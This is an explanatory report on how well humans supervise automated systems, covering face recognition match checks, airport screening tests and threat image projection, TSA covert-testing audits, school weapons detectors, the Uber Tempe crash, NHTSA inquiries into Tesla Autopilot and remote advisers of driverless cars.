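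A second person does not necessarily catch a false match, which matters for the EU's rule that two people must confirm some matches before anyone acts on them. In several US cases, police put the software's match into a photo line-up and asked a witness to choose. The other people in the line-up looked less like the culprit, so the witness picked the lookalike. This seemed to confirm the match, but the witness was relying on the same resemblance as the software. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

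Some police may skip the check. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. He alleges that the detective relied only on a face recognition match, although department policy allowed such matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed and held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Like Lipps's bank records, this evidence concerned where the suspect had been, so a resemblance between two faces could not distort it.

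## How well does human screening work at real checkpoints?

At one European airport, screeners missed about 20% of the prohibited items that undercover testers hid in cabin bags. Leaked results from US checkpoints reportedly showed officers missing about 95% of test items in 2015 and about 80% in 2017. Much of this gap may come from differences in what the testers carried, where they hid it and which machines they had to get past. Threat image projection produces far more data than covert tests do, but it measures only how well screeners read images.

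### How threat image projection works

The system starts with a library of X-ray images of weapons and bombs with no bag around them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes an airport with two libraries of about 1,000 images each. Most showed bombs, and every object appeared in four images taken from different angles. When a passenger's bag goes through the machine, the system may merge one of these images into the picture of the bag at a random position. The screener sees a single picture and decides about the bag as usual.

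A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added a fake threat to the image. If it had, the fake threat disappears and the screener inspects the bag again, because the bag could still contain a real one. If it had not, a colleague searches the bag. The system records each fake threat as a hit or a miss. Under European rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must take extra training and pass a test before they screen bags again. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

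Airports typically add fake threats to 1–4% of bags. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used 2.9%. Covert tests add a few more targets, which brings the total to about 2–4% of bags.

### Does projection offset the rarity of real threats?

Projection is partly meant to counter the low-prevalence effect by making targets more common. If ten bags in a million contain a real bomb, a projection rate of 3% makes threats on the screen 3,000 times as common as real ones. But most of the experiments that found the effect put targets in a similar share of images, about 2–5%, and people still missed many of them.

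Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever meet projected threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it added no threat to the image. The system would give the same report for a bag with a real gun in it. Covert tests with physical objects give screeners a reason to keep looking after that report.

Feedback on hits and misses may also help keep screeners motivated. Buser and colleagues did not compare screeners with and without projection, so it is still unclear how much projection improves the detection of real threats.

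### How realistic are the images?

For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. After correcting for the over-representation of missed images in their sample, they estimated that 34% of projections had a visible fault or showed an implausible situation. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others a bomb floated at an angle above a flat laptop. Other images might look technically perfect but show a threat where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

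Most of these problems occurred with trays of loose items. At least one appeared in 65% of the images in which the system projected a threat onto a jacket, a wallet or shoes in a tray, compared with 8% of those in which it projected the threat onto a bag. Bags are cluttered enough that a threat in an odd position can look natural.

A screener who learns to spot such faults can score well without getting better at finding weapons. The 34% probably overstates how often this happens, because the researchers had trained the raters for an hour to look for faults. When first asked whether each image looked artificial in general, the raters said yes for only 14%. The simplest remedy might be to stop projecting threats onto loose items, though screeners would then get no practice at finding weapons in trays.

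### Do the scores measure ability?

A screener's score depends partly on luck, because some projections are much easier than others. Even if all were equally hard, a screener who finds 80% of them in the long run could easily score anywhere from 72% to 88% on a set of 100. Buser and colleagues therefore examined 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners saw over four years. They split each screener's results into two random halves and checked whether those who did well in one half also did well in the other.

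From this they calculated the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. By the formula, 200 would give 0.82.

A reliability of 0.7 is high enough to compare groups, such as two teams with different machines, but too low to decide which screeners need retraining. For that, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. In the first half-year of their data, reaching 0.8 took 159 projections per screener, and reaching 0.9 took 357. By the last half-year, even 0.7 took 189, and more than half of the screeners had seen fewer than that. Hit rates had risen over the four years until many screeners were close to the maximum, so the scores no longer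 separated them well. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, which would still leave many in use for years.

Reliable scores could still measure the wrong thing, so Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests of 474 screeners. Testers carried guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items in their bags. The X-ray machines had no automatic explosives detection, so the screeners had to find every item themselves, and they found 79%. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding an item, which would raise a hit rate of 79% to about 85%.

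How well the tester had hidden the item mattered much more. Based on the researchers' model, an average screener would find a gun about 82% of the time in the easiest tests and 35% in the hardest. Hindsight could explain part of that difference, because the airport's quality team reviewed the difficulty ratings after it knew whether the screener had found the item. But an airport can clearly raise or lower its covert test results a lot by changing how well testers hide items.

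The link between the two kinds of score is weaker evidence of ability than it looks, because neither score accounts for false alarms. The projection system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, many of them because passengers had left large bottles or electronics inside. A screener can therefore raise both scores by rejecting more bags, and an airport that rewards high projection scores may simply get more searches.

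Projection scores were also higher than covert test results. A screener who finds 90% of projected threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

### Covert tests in the United States

The best-known covert test results come from a leak. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, ABC News, 2015) reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA officers in 67 of 70 tests. Its sources were officials who knew the results of an audit by the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department. According to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, John Roth, the Inspector General at the time, told Congress that the results surprised neither his office nor the TSA, because the TSA's own covert tests had produced similar results.

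The figure for 2017 is less certain. The Blaze (2017) recounted that when ABC News asked an unnamed source whether officers had failed 80% of the Inspector General's new tests, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." The public version of DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) is a single paragraph with no test results. It reports weaknesses in equipment, procedures and officers' performance, and makes eight recommendations, which the TSA accepted.

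Officers caught about one test item in 20 in 2015 and one in five in 2017, but the public can't tell from these figures whether officers improved. It doesn't know how many tests the second figure covers, what the testers carried or how they hid it. If the testers chose easier hiding places in 2017, detection could have risen even if officers were no better at screening. The TSA classifies trends and comparisons as well as the results themselves, as DHS OIG (2015) explained to Congress. There are good reasons to hide from attackers which methods work, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the money Congress spends on screening improves it.

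### What a covert test measures

A covert test measures the machine, the procedure and the people together. To catch a tester with a fake bomb under their clothes, for example, a body scanner has to raise an alarm, an officer has to respond with a search, and the search has to find the item:

P(caught) = P(scanner raises an alarm) × P(officer searches, given an alarm) × P(search finds the item)

Suppose the scanner raises an alarm for 40% of the testers, and officers search 95% of those testers and find the item in 90% of the searches. The officers then handle 86% of these alarms correctly, but the checkpoint catches only 34% of the testers. Even if the officers made no mistakes, it would catch only 40%.

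The leaked 95% failure rate from 2015 is a poor guide to how many weapons people overlook in X-ray images. According to Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening*, the extremely high failure rates that year concerned the use of body scanners. An officer with a body scanner mostly reacts to its alarms, whereas a screener at an X-ray machine has to search the image. Comparing the 95% with the 21% that the European screeners missed would therefore be unfair to the Americans.

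Sometimes the screening equipment is faulty. Officers at Minneapolis–St. Paul airport reportedly failed nine of 12 covert tests and passed two. The other test was inconclusive, apparently because a badly calibrated body scanner did not detect simulated explosives on the tester. The account in Defense Daily's *Briefing* relies on a local television station's unnamed sources.

The TSA has not always been able to tell whether a machine was at fault. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) describes an audit of checked-baggage screening in which the Inspector General's office found both human and technical failures. The testimony adds that the TSA had no process for working out why equipment had failed a test, and could not check for itself whether the explosives detectors at airports still met the required standard. The agency had spent $540 million on checked-baggage equipment since 2009 and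 $11 million on training, but test results did not improve over that period.

### When officers know about the test

Covert tests also overstate performance if officers can tell that a test is under way. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this problem in *Aviation Security* (2019). At the time, teams from TSA headquarters and from the airports ran the same test scenarios, so GAO could compare their results. It calculated detection rates from about 15,600 tests run between late 2016 and early 2018.

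In all three six-month periods that GAO examined, officers at passenger checkpoints caught more test items when the local airport team ran the test, and the gap was larger than the TSA's own quality standard allowed. For checked baggage, the two sets of results were close enough to meet the standard. An independent contractor had found the same problem in 2015, when officers did worse on its tests than on identical tests run by local staff.

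GAO's auditors also watched 22 of these tests in person. Officers passed every test run by an airport team but failed many run by the headquarters teams. At one airport, the local official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, as was usual there. At another, an officer told the auditors that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. The tests also varied in difficulty because about 80 local teams built their own fake bombs and packed their own bags.

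The TSA nevertheless used the airport teams' results in its quarterly reports to the White House budget office. After a similar finding in 2016, the TSA had issued guidance telling airports to vary test times and recruit testers whom officers would not recognise. GAO's comparison suggests that this guidance was not enough.

Identifying the cause of a failure was no easier. After each failed test, the tester had to record whether the officer lacked knowledge, lacked skill or did not take the procedure seriously enough. The headquarters testers GAO observed told its auditors that they chose one of these causes by default, after ruling out the other two. All three causes are faults of the officer, so nobody can tell from these records how often a confusing procedure or an overloaded checkpoint caused a failure.

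A separate TSA office ran better tests, which covered equipment and procedures as well as officers. It chose airports at random, told local managers only just before the tests began, and tested several checkpoints at once so that word could not spread. In one scenario, it tried 280 times to get assembled explosive devices through in carry-on bags. GAO judged the resulting reports sound. Since 2015, the office had submitted nine weaknesses to a new TSA process for fixing them, but the agency had formally resolved none by September 2018. The TSA sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should deal with a problem. It agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations.

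### The 2025 audit

On 8 July 2025, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the general rule that passengers must take off their shoes at US checkpoints. The Inspector General's staff found in covert tests that the TSA's scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*. The Inspector General, Joseph Cuffari, sent Noem an urgent warning on 26 August.

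In March 2026, letters described in CBS News' *A security warning, buried* showed how DHS had responded. In September 2025, DHS restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Cuffari's office issued its final report on 1 November, and DHS had 90 days to state whether it agreed and what it would do. Noem told Congress that the department had already carried out all the recommendations. On 4 March 2026, Cuffari wrote to the TSA that his office had received no evidence of this, "written or oral", and the recommendations remained officially unresolved.

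Accounts differ on how much the TSA knew. In an April 2026 letter, reprinted in her office's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, Sen. Tammy Duckworth wrote that the TSA's acting head had testified to reading the final report in November 2025 and agreeing with it. The acting head may have read a version without the restricted finding, but Duckworth does not clarify this in the letter.

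Spokespeople for DHS and the TSA called the report misleading and maintained that the agencies had taken all the recommended steps, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. They also pointed to more than 1,000 covert tests of the agencies' own. The number of tests is weak evidence without the results, especially given what GAO found about tests that the TSA runs on itself. In November 2026, Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing that the policy had never put travellers at risk, according to Price (2026) in *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*.

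The reports on this audit give no overall failure rate, so its results can't be compared with the leaked failure rates from 2015 and 2017. The finding about shoes, at least, is not evidence that officers were careless. When passengers took off their shoes, a screener could see inside them on the X-ray. Under the new policy, an officer usually has no image of the shoes, and if the body scanner raises no alarm, nothing prompts a search.

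### Weapons detectors at schools and stadiums

Many US schools and stadiums use walk-through detectors with software designed to distinguish weapons from phones and keys, so people can keep walking with their bags. A guard searches only those who set off an alarm. As with image on alarm at airports, the guard can correct the machine's false alarms but not its misses.

In a 2024 case, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, a prominent maker of these detectors, of exaggerating how well its product found weapons and ignored harmless belongings. The settlement barred Evolv from making such claims without evidence and allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. According to the complaint, the detector at one school missed a knife that someone then used to stab a student. Raising the detector's sensitivity after the attack caused many more false alarms.

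New York's police tried Evolv's detectors in the subway the same year. The detectors found some knives but no guns, and false alarms far outnumbered the knives. Such a trial can measure false alarms but not misses, because nobody searches the people the detector lets through.

Even a fairly low false alarm rate leads guards to make many searches that find nothing. Suppose 1,000 students enter a school each morning and the detector flags 5% of them by mistake. Guards then make 50 needless searches a day, or 1,000 in a month with 20 school days. If one student a month brings a weapon and the detector flags it, about one alarm in 1,000 is correct. A guard who has traced hundreds of alarms to laptops may see a laptop in the next bag, assume it set off the detector and miss the knife beside it.

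Projection can't measure how often this happens, because the guard searches a real bag, not an image. To find out, a school would have to send testers through with hidden weapons and count separately the weapons the detector missed and those the guard failed to find after an alarm.

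## Can a driver supervise a car that mostly drives itself?

Drivers often fail to catch an automated car's mistakes, even when the danger has been in view for several seconds. Some are looking at a phone. Others are watching the road but expect the car to handle what is ahead, and they act too late or not at all. Paid test drivers have the same difficulties as customers. Neither group can pause to think, as a security screener can by stopping the belt.

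### Why better automation can make supervision harder

People who monitor machines are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare, much as screeners are more likely to miss a weapon when weapons are rare. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, reviews research on this kind of monitoring and concludes that "humans are very poor at this task".

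A system that makes fewer mistakes can lead to more crashes if the driver pays less attention. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 1% of these mistakes. If every missed mistake ends in a crash, there is one crash per 100,000 miles. A new version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver now pays less attention and misses 20% of them. There is now one crash per 50,000 miles, twice the earlier rate.

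However, the driver's miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a car that made a mistake less than once in 100,000 miles would be safer than the original even with the driver asleep. The danger is greatest in between, when the car drives well enough that people stop watching it but still needs supervision.

Drivers can stop paying attention even when they know the rules. After trying Tesla's driver assistance system, Autopilot, in 2016, the company's president at the time, Jon McNeill, wrote in an email that he "got so comfortable under Autopilot" that he drove past his exits while busy with emails or calls (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). He added that he knew this was not a recommended use.

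### Watching the road without expecting to act

Drivers look away more when the car steers. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites studies of hands-off Level 2 driving in which drivers looked around more widely and looked at the centre of the road less often.

Drivers who see a hazard may still respond late. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator experiment in which people braked or steered significantly later when supervising the car than when driving it, and were closer to a collision by the time they did. They did not consistently look at the hazards any later. The delay in looking was significant for only one event, a pedestrian who turned out to pose no danger, and the researchers suspect that this result arose by chance.

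*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports a more serious failure in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour as it followed another vehicle. That vehicle then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid without the automation's help. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it.

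The car's reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the 21 crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers also have to understand that they need to act. Half an hour of faultless driving by the car may have raised the drivers' threshold for intervening.

With only 76 drivers, the true crash rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. People on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them get hurt, or may not think a garbage bag is worth swerving for. On the other hand, drivers on public roads may go months without seeing their car fail, which gives them more reason to trust it than a half-hour test does.

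### How long a takeover takes

In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from automation. At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in that time. Under hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, the car then travels another 61 metres before it stops.

The average takeover time understates the risk because crashes happen to the slowest drivers. If nine drivers take over in 2 seconds and one takes 9 seconds, the average is 2.7 seconds. In an emergency that allows 4 seconds, one in ten would crash even though the average is under the limit.

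Researchers also usually stop timing a takeover when the driver first brakes or steers, though that first action may be clumsy or wrong. In most of these experiments, an alarm prompted drivers to take over, whereas the driver of a Level 2 car usually has to notice the car's mistake unaided.

Drivers find it especially hard to notice in time that the car has failed to do something. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 45 mph. If it normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it starts to slow about 67 metres before the line. Until then the driver has no reason to suspect a problem. If the car doesn't slow, it reaches the last point where hard braking can still stop it at the line, about 25 metres away, two seconds later. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to start braking will go through the stop sign.

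This kind of error has killed people. A Tesla Model 3 with its driver assistance on ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field, according to *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026).

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the employee.

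| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
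| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first standing still, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; too late to steer around it; holds back from braking hard for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
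| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected the woman early but failed to predict where she was going. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements and treated her as a new object. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

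Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software gave the operator no warning. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision when the pause ended, the software would only slow the car gradually, even though braking harder would have softened the impact. Uber relied on the operator to brake in these situations, but she had a fifth of a second to respond after the alarm sounded.

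She was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

The video from the car makes the crash look harder to avoid than it was. The woman is visible in it for only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much further than the camera. They calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. The average takeover time of 2.7 seconds falls within that range, so the margin was small. Even late braking would have reduced the impact speed.

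### Uber's choices

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and prosecutors later charged the operator. The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures to keep them attentive.

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat ready to take over, and the other used a laptop to monitor the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and gave both jobs to the driver. This let the company run more test cars. But the driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her who might notice a pedestrian or complain if she watched a television show.

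Uber already had cameras that filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Spot checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

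Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. With the standard emergency braking and no response from a driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when a British research centre recreated the crash with a dummy, the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

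Uber put the second person back when it resumed testing in December 2018. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause and limited its cars to 25 mph. A new camera system warned operators who looked away for several seconds and reported them to a supervisor. These changes show how much Uber could have done earlier to rely less on the operator.

### What regulators found about Autopilot

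Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle in front. It is a Level 2 system, so a customer using it has much the same job as the Uber operator, but no training. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, closed its first inquiry into Autopilot without identifying a pattern of defects, but a later inquiry found one.

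For that inquiry, the regulator reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). In another 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

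In most of the frontal crashes with adequate data, drivers had plenty of time to react. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of them. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 with at least ten seconds, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In 135 incidents for which the regulator could establish the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

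These figures show that when drivers failed, it was often for some reason other than lack of time. They don't measure how often drivers fail, because a driver who takes over successfully doesn't appear in a crash report.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems. It found that Tesla combined unusually capable automation with weak checks on driver attention. Autopilot also resisted drivers who tried to correct the steering and then switched its own steering off, while other systems let the driver steer and resumed afterwards. Tesla's design discouraged small corrections that might have kept drivers involved, and it made accidental disengagement more likely. One driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without switching Autopilot off.

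### The recall and later inquiries

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update meant to improve how Autopilot keeps drivers attentive. According to Kahn and colleagues, the update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching the automatic steering on and off, and added checks when drivers switched it on. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose access to automatic steering. The update came with an optional text summary but no training.

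NHTSA closed its inquiry in April 2024 and opened another the same day to examine whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that the agency had identified 20 relevant crashes after the update. Tesla had told the regulator that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse. The crash counts published since then don't show whether the remedy worked, because they don't cover comparable driving before and after the update.

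Other inquiries concern Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also steers through junctions and changes lanes but still requires supervision. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. In October 2025, it opened an inquiry into 2.88 million cars over traffic violations such as running red lights. The regulator was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*. In six cases, a Tesla had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

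The 2025 inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall if the regulator finds an unreasonable safety risk. In September 2026, a headline on the Chinese news site Sina still described the 2.88 million cars as under investigation (*288万辆特斯拉被调查*, 2026).

Federal data for July 2026 include 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, four of them fatal, which *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) describes as a monthly record. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, based on the same kind of federal filing. The public records are redacted, so it is hard to tell whether a driver could have prevented a crash. The counts also don't show whether driving has become more dangerous, since they would rise if people used the systems for more miles.

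A crash with driver assistance on can result from the driver's own action rather than a failure to supervise the system. In Texas, a Tesla hit a family's house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### Cameras that watch the driver

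Cars can check a driver's attention by measuring force on the steering wheel or by filming the driver's face. A steering sensor shows at most that someone is holding the wheel. NHTSA points out that the drivers in the Autopilot crashes had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged. Most still reacted late or not at all. NHTSA also questioned Tesla about a setting that let people drive long distances without being prompted to touch the wheel, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Receives Special Order From NHTSA Concerning Autopilot Probe*.

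A camera can estimate where the driver is looking, so it can detect someone who is holding the wheel while reading a phone. A camera could have helped in the Tempe crash, though probably not by warning the operator in the last few seconds. She looked down six seconds before the impact, so an alert after she had looked away for three seconds would have come three seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that she had to be braking hard about two seconds before the impact to stop in time, which would have left her about one second to look up, understand the situation and brake.

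The camera would have been more useful earlier in the trip, when her 26.5-second look at the phone would have triggered an alert and a report to a supervisor more than 20 minutes before the crash. Customers have no supervisor, but a car can disable automatic steering for someone who keeps looking away. One driver in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said the car would beep and then "kick you out" after they forgot to nudge the wheel.

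Cameras that track gaze are less useful for drivers who watch the road but don't expect to act. A camera would have classified the 21 drivers who crashed on the test track as attentive. Getting drivers to watch the road still helps, because a driver who never sees a hazard can't respond to it. But a manufacturer that reports only how long its drivers watch the road hasn't shown that they will brake when they need to.

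Cameras could also support the opposite arrangement, in which the person drives and the computer takes over only if they stop watching the road. Emergency braking already works in a similar way. This arrangement keeps the driver in practice and leaves the computer to monitor for rare events over long periods.

### The case for supervised driving

People also crash when they drive without automation, often because they are distracted. A supervised car crashes only if the software makes a mistake and the driver fails to correct it, or if the driver causes the crash by intervening. If the software rarely makes mistakes, a supervised car could be safer than a person driving without automation, even if the driver misses many of those mistakes. In the test-track experiments, most drivers avoided the object.

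Tesla's published figures seem to support this argument, but they are incomplete. They show fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than without it. According to NHTSA, Tesla usually counts only crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Tesla also learns of crashes mainly through the car's mobile connection, which fails if there is no signal or the crash damages the antenna. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had not reported to the company.

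If Tesla misses the same share of crashes with and without Autopilot, comparing the two crash rates could still be fair. A bigger problem is that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose cars crash once every four million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of other miles are on motorways, cars with Autopilot on will crash once every 3.1 million miles and the others once every 1.3 million, so Autopilot will look more than twice as safe even though it makes no difference.

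A fair test would compare the same kinds of cars and drivers on the same roads, with the assistance on and off. All the cars should have automatic emergency braking, since its benefits could otherwise be mistaken for those of supervised steering. This comparison would show whether the driver and the system together are safer than the driver alone. To learn how many of the system's mistakes drivers catch, researchers would also need to count successful interventions.

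### Why Google gave up on takeovers

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, at first considered a car that would drive itself on motorways while its owner stayed ready to take over. In autumn 2012, the project lent test cars to other Google employees, who had to promise to pay attention the whole time and knew the car was filming them.

The employees soon stopped watching the road. In its monthly report for October 2015, the project described one who turned round while the car was travelling at 65 mph to look on the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. It concluded that people trust the technology very quickly once they see that it works, and then find it difficult to switch back to driving. Google decided to build a car that would never need its passenger to take over.

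This was an informal trial, and the project did not publish how many employees lost attention or how often. The result is still significant because these employees had promised to watch the road and knew about the camera. The decision also meant that the software had to handle its own failures and bring the car to a safe stop without a driver to fall back on. Software that could do this took years longer to develop than a motorway assistant would have. During that time, Google still relied on trained test drivers in its prototypes to catch the software's mistakes.

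## How reliable are the remote workers who advise driverless cars?

Driverless cars still send questions to remote workers, and nobody outside the companies that run the cars knows how often the workers answer wrongly. In the best-documented mistake, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote worker gave a wrong answer about the bus's signals. The car's software can reject advice, but it often requests help because its own assessment is uncertain, which leaves it little to check the answer against. Workers can also fall behind when many cars need help at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco.

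### What happens when a car asks for help

Waymo's software sends a request for advice when it detects an ambiguous situation. It sometimes does this even when it could confidently continue, as Waymo explained in one of the letters that Aurora (2026) and six other companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey. The system passes the request to an available worker whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. The tasks range from simple ones, such as checking whether a car is clean, to harder ones, such as finding a path around an obstacle.

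According to Waymo, the worker sees the live camera images and a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. The worker then answers the question, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane, or proposes a path.

Meanwhile, the software keeps working on the problem, and in the vast majority of cases it finds a solution before the worker replies. Before using the worker's advice, the software compares it with what the car's sensors detect, and may follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the worker then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car.

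The software settles most questions by itself, so the workers' answers matter mainly in the rest, which are probably harder than average for people too. Even if the workers' error rate is low across all requests, it could therefore be higher among the answers that cars actually use.

### What the companies disclose

According to Waymo, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any given time in February 2026 for its fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. About half of the workers were in the United States and half in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between car and worker was 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

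Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies, and all seven refused to disclose how often their workers intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. It also argued that the number of requests reveals little about its software, because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is reasonable, since a car that requests help often may just be cautious. But Markey also asked how often a worker's input changed what the car planned to do. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would not have the same problem.

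Motional disclosed a little more. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by March 2026 only about 6% did. The software evidently got better at passing obstacles, but without the total number of interactions we can't tell whether the cars need less help overall.

| Company | What remote workers can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | Not disclosed |
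| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres or approve the car's proposals | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plans or suggest paths | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive slowly | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Advise and propose paths | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
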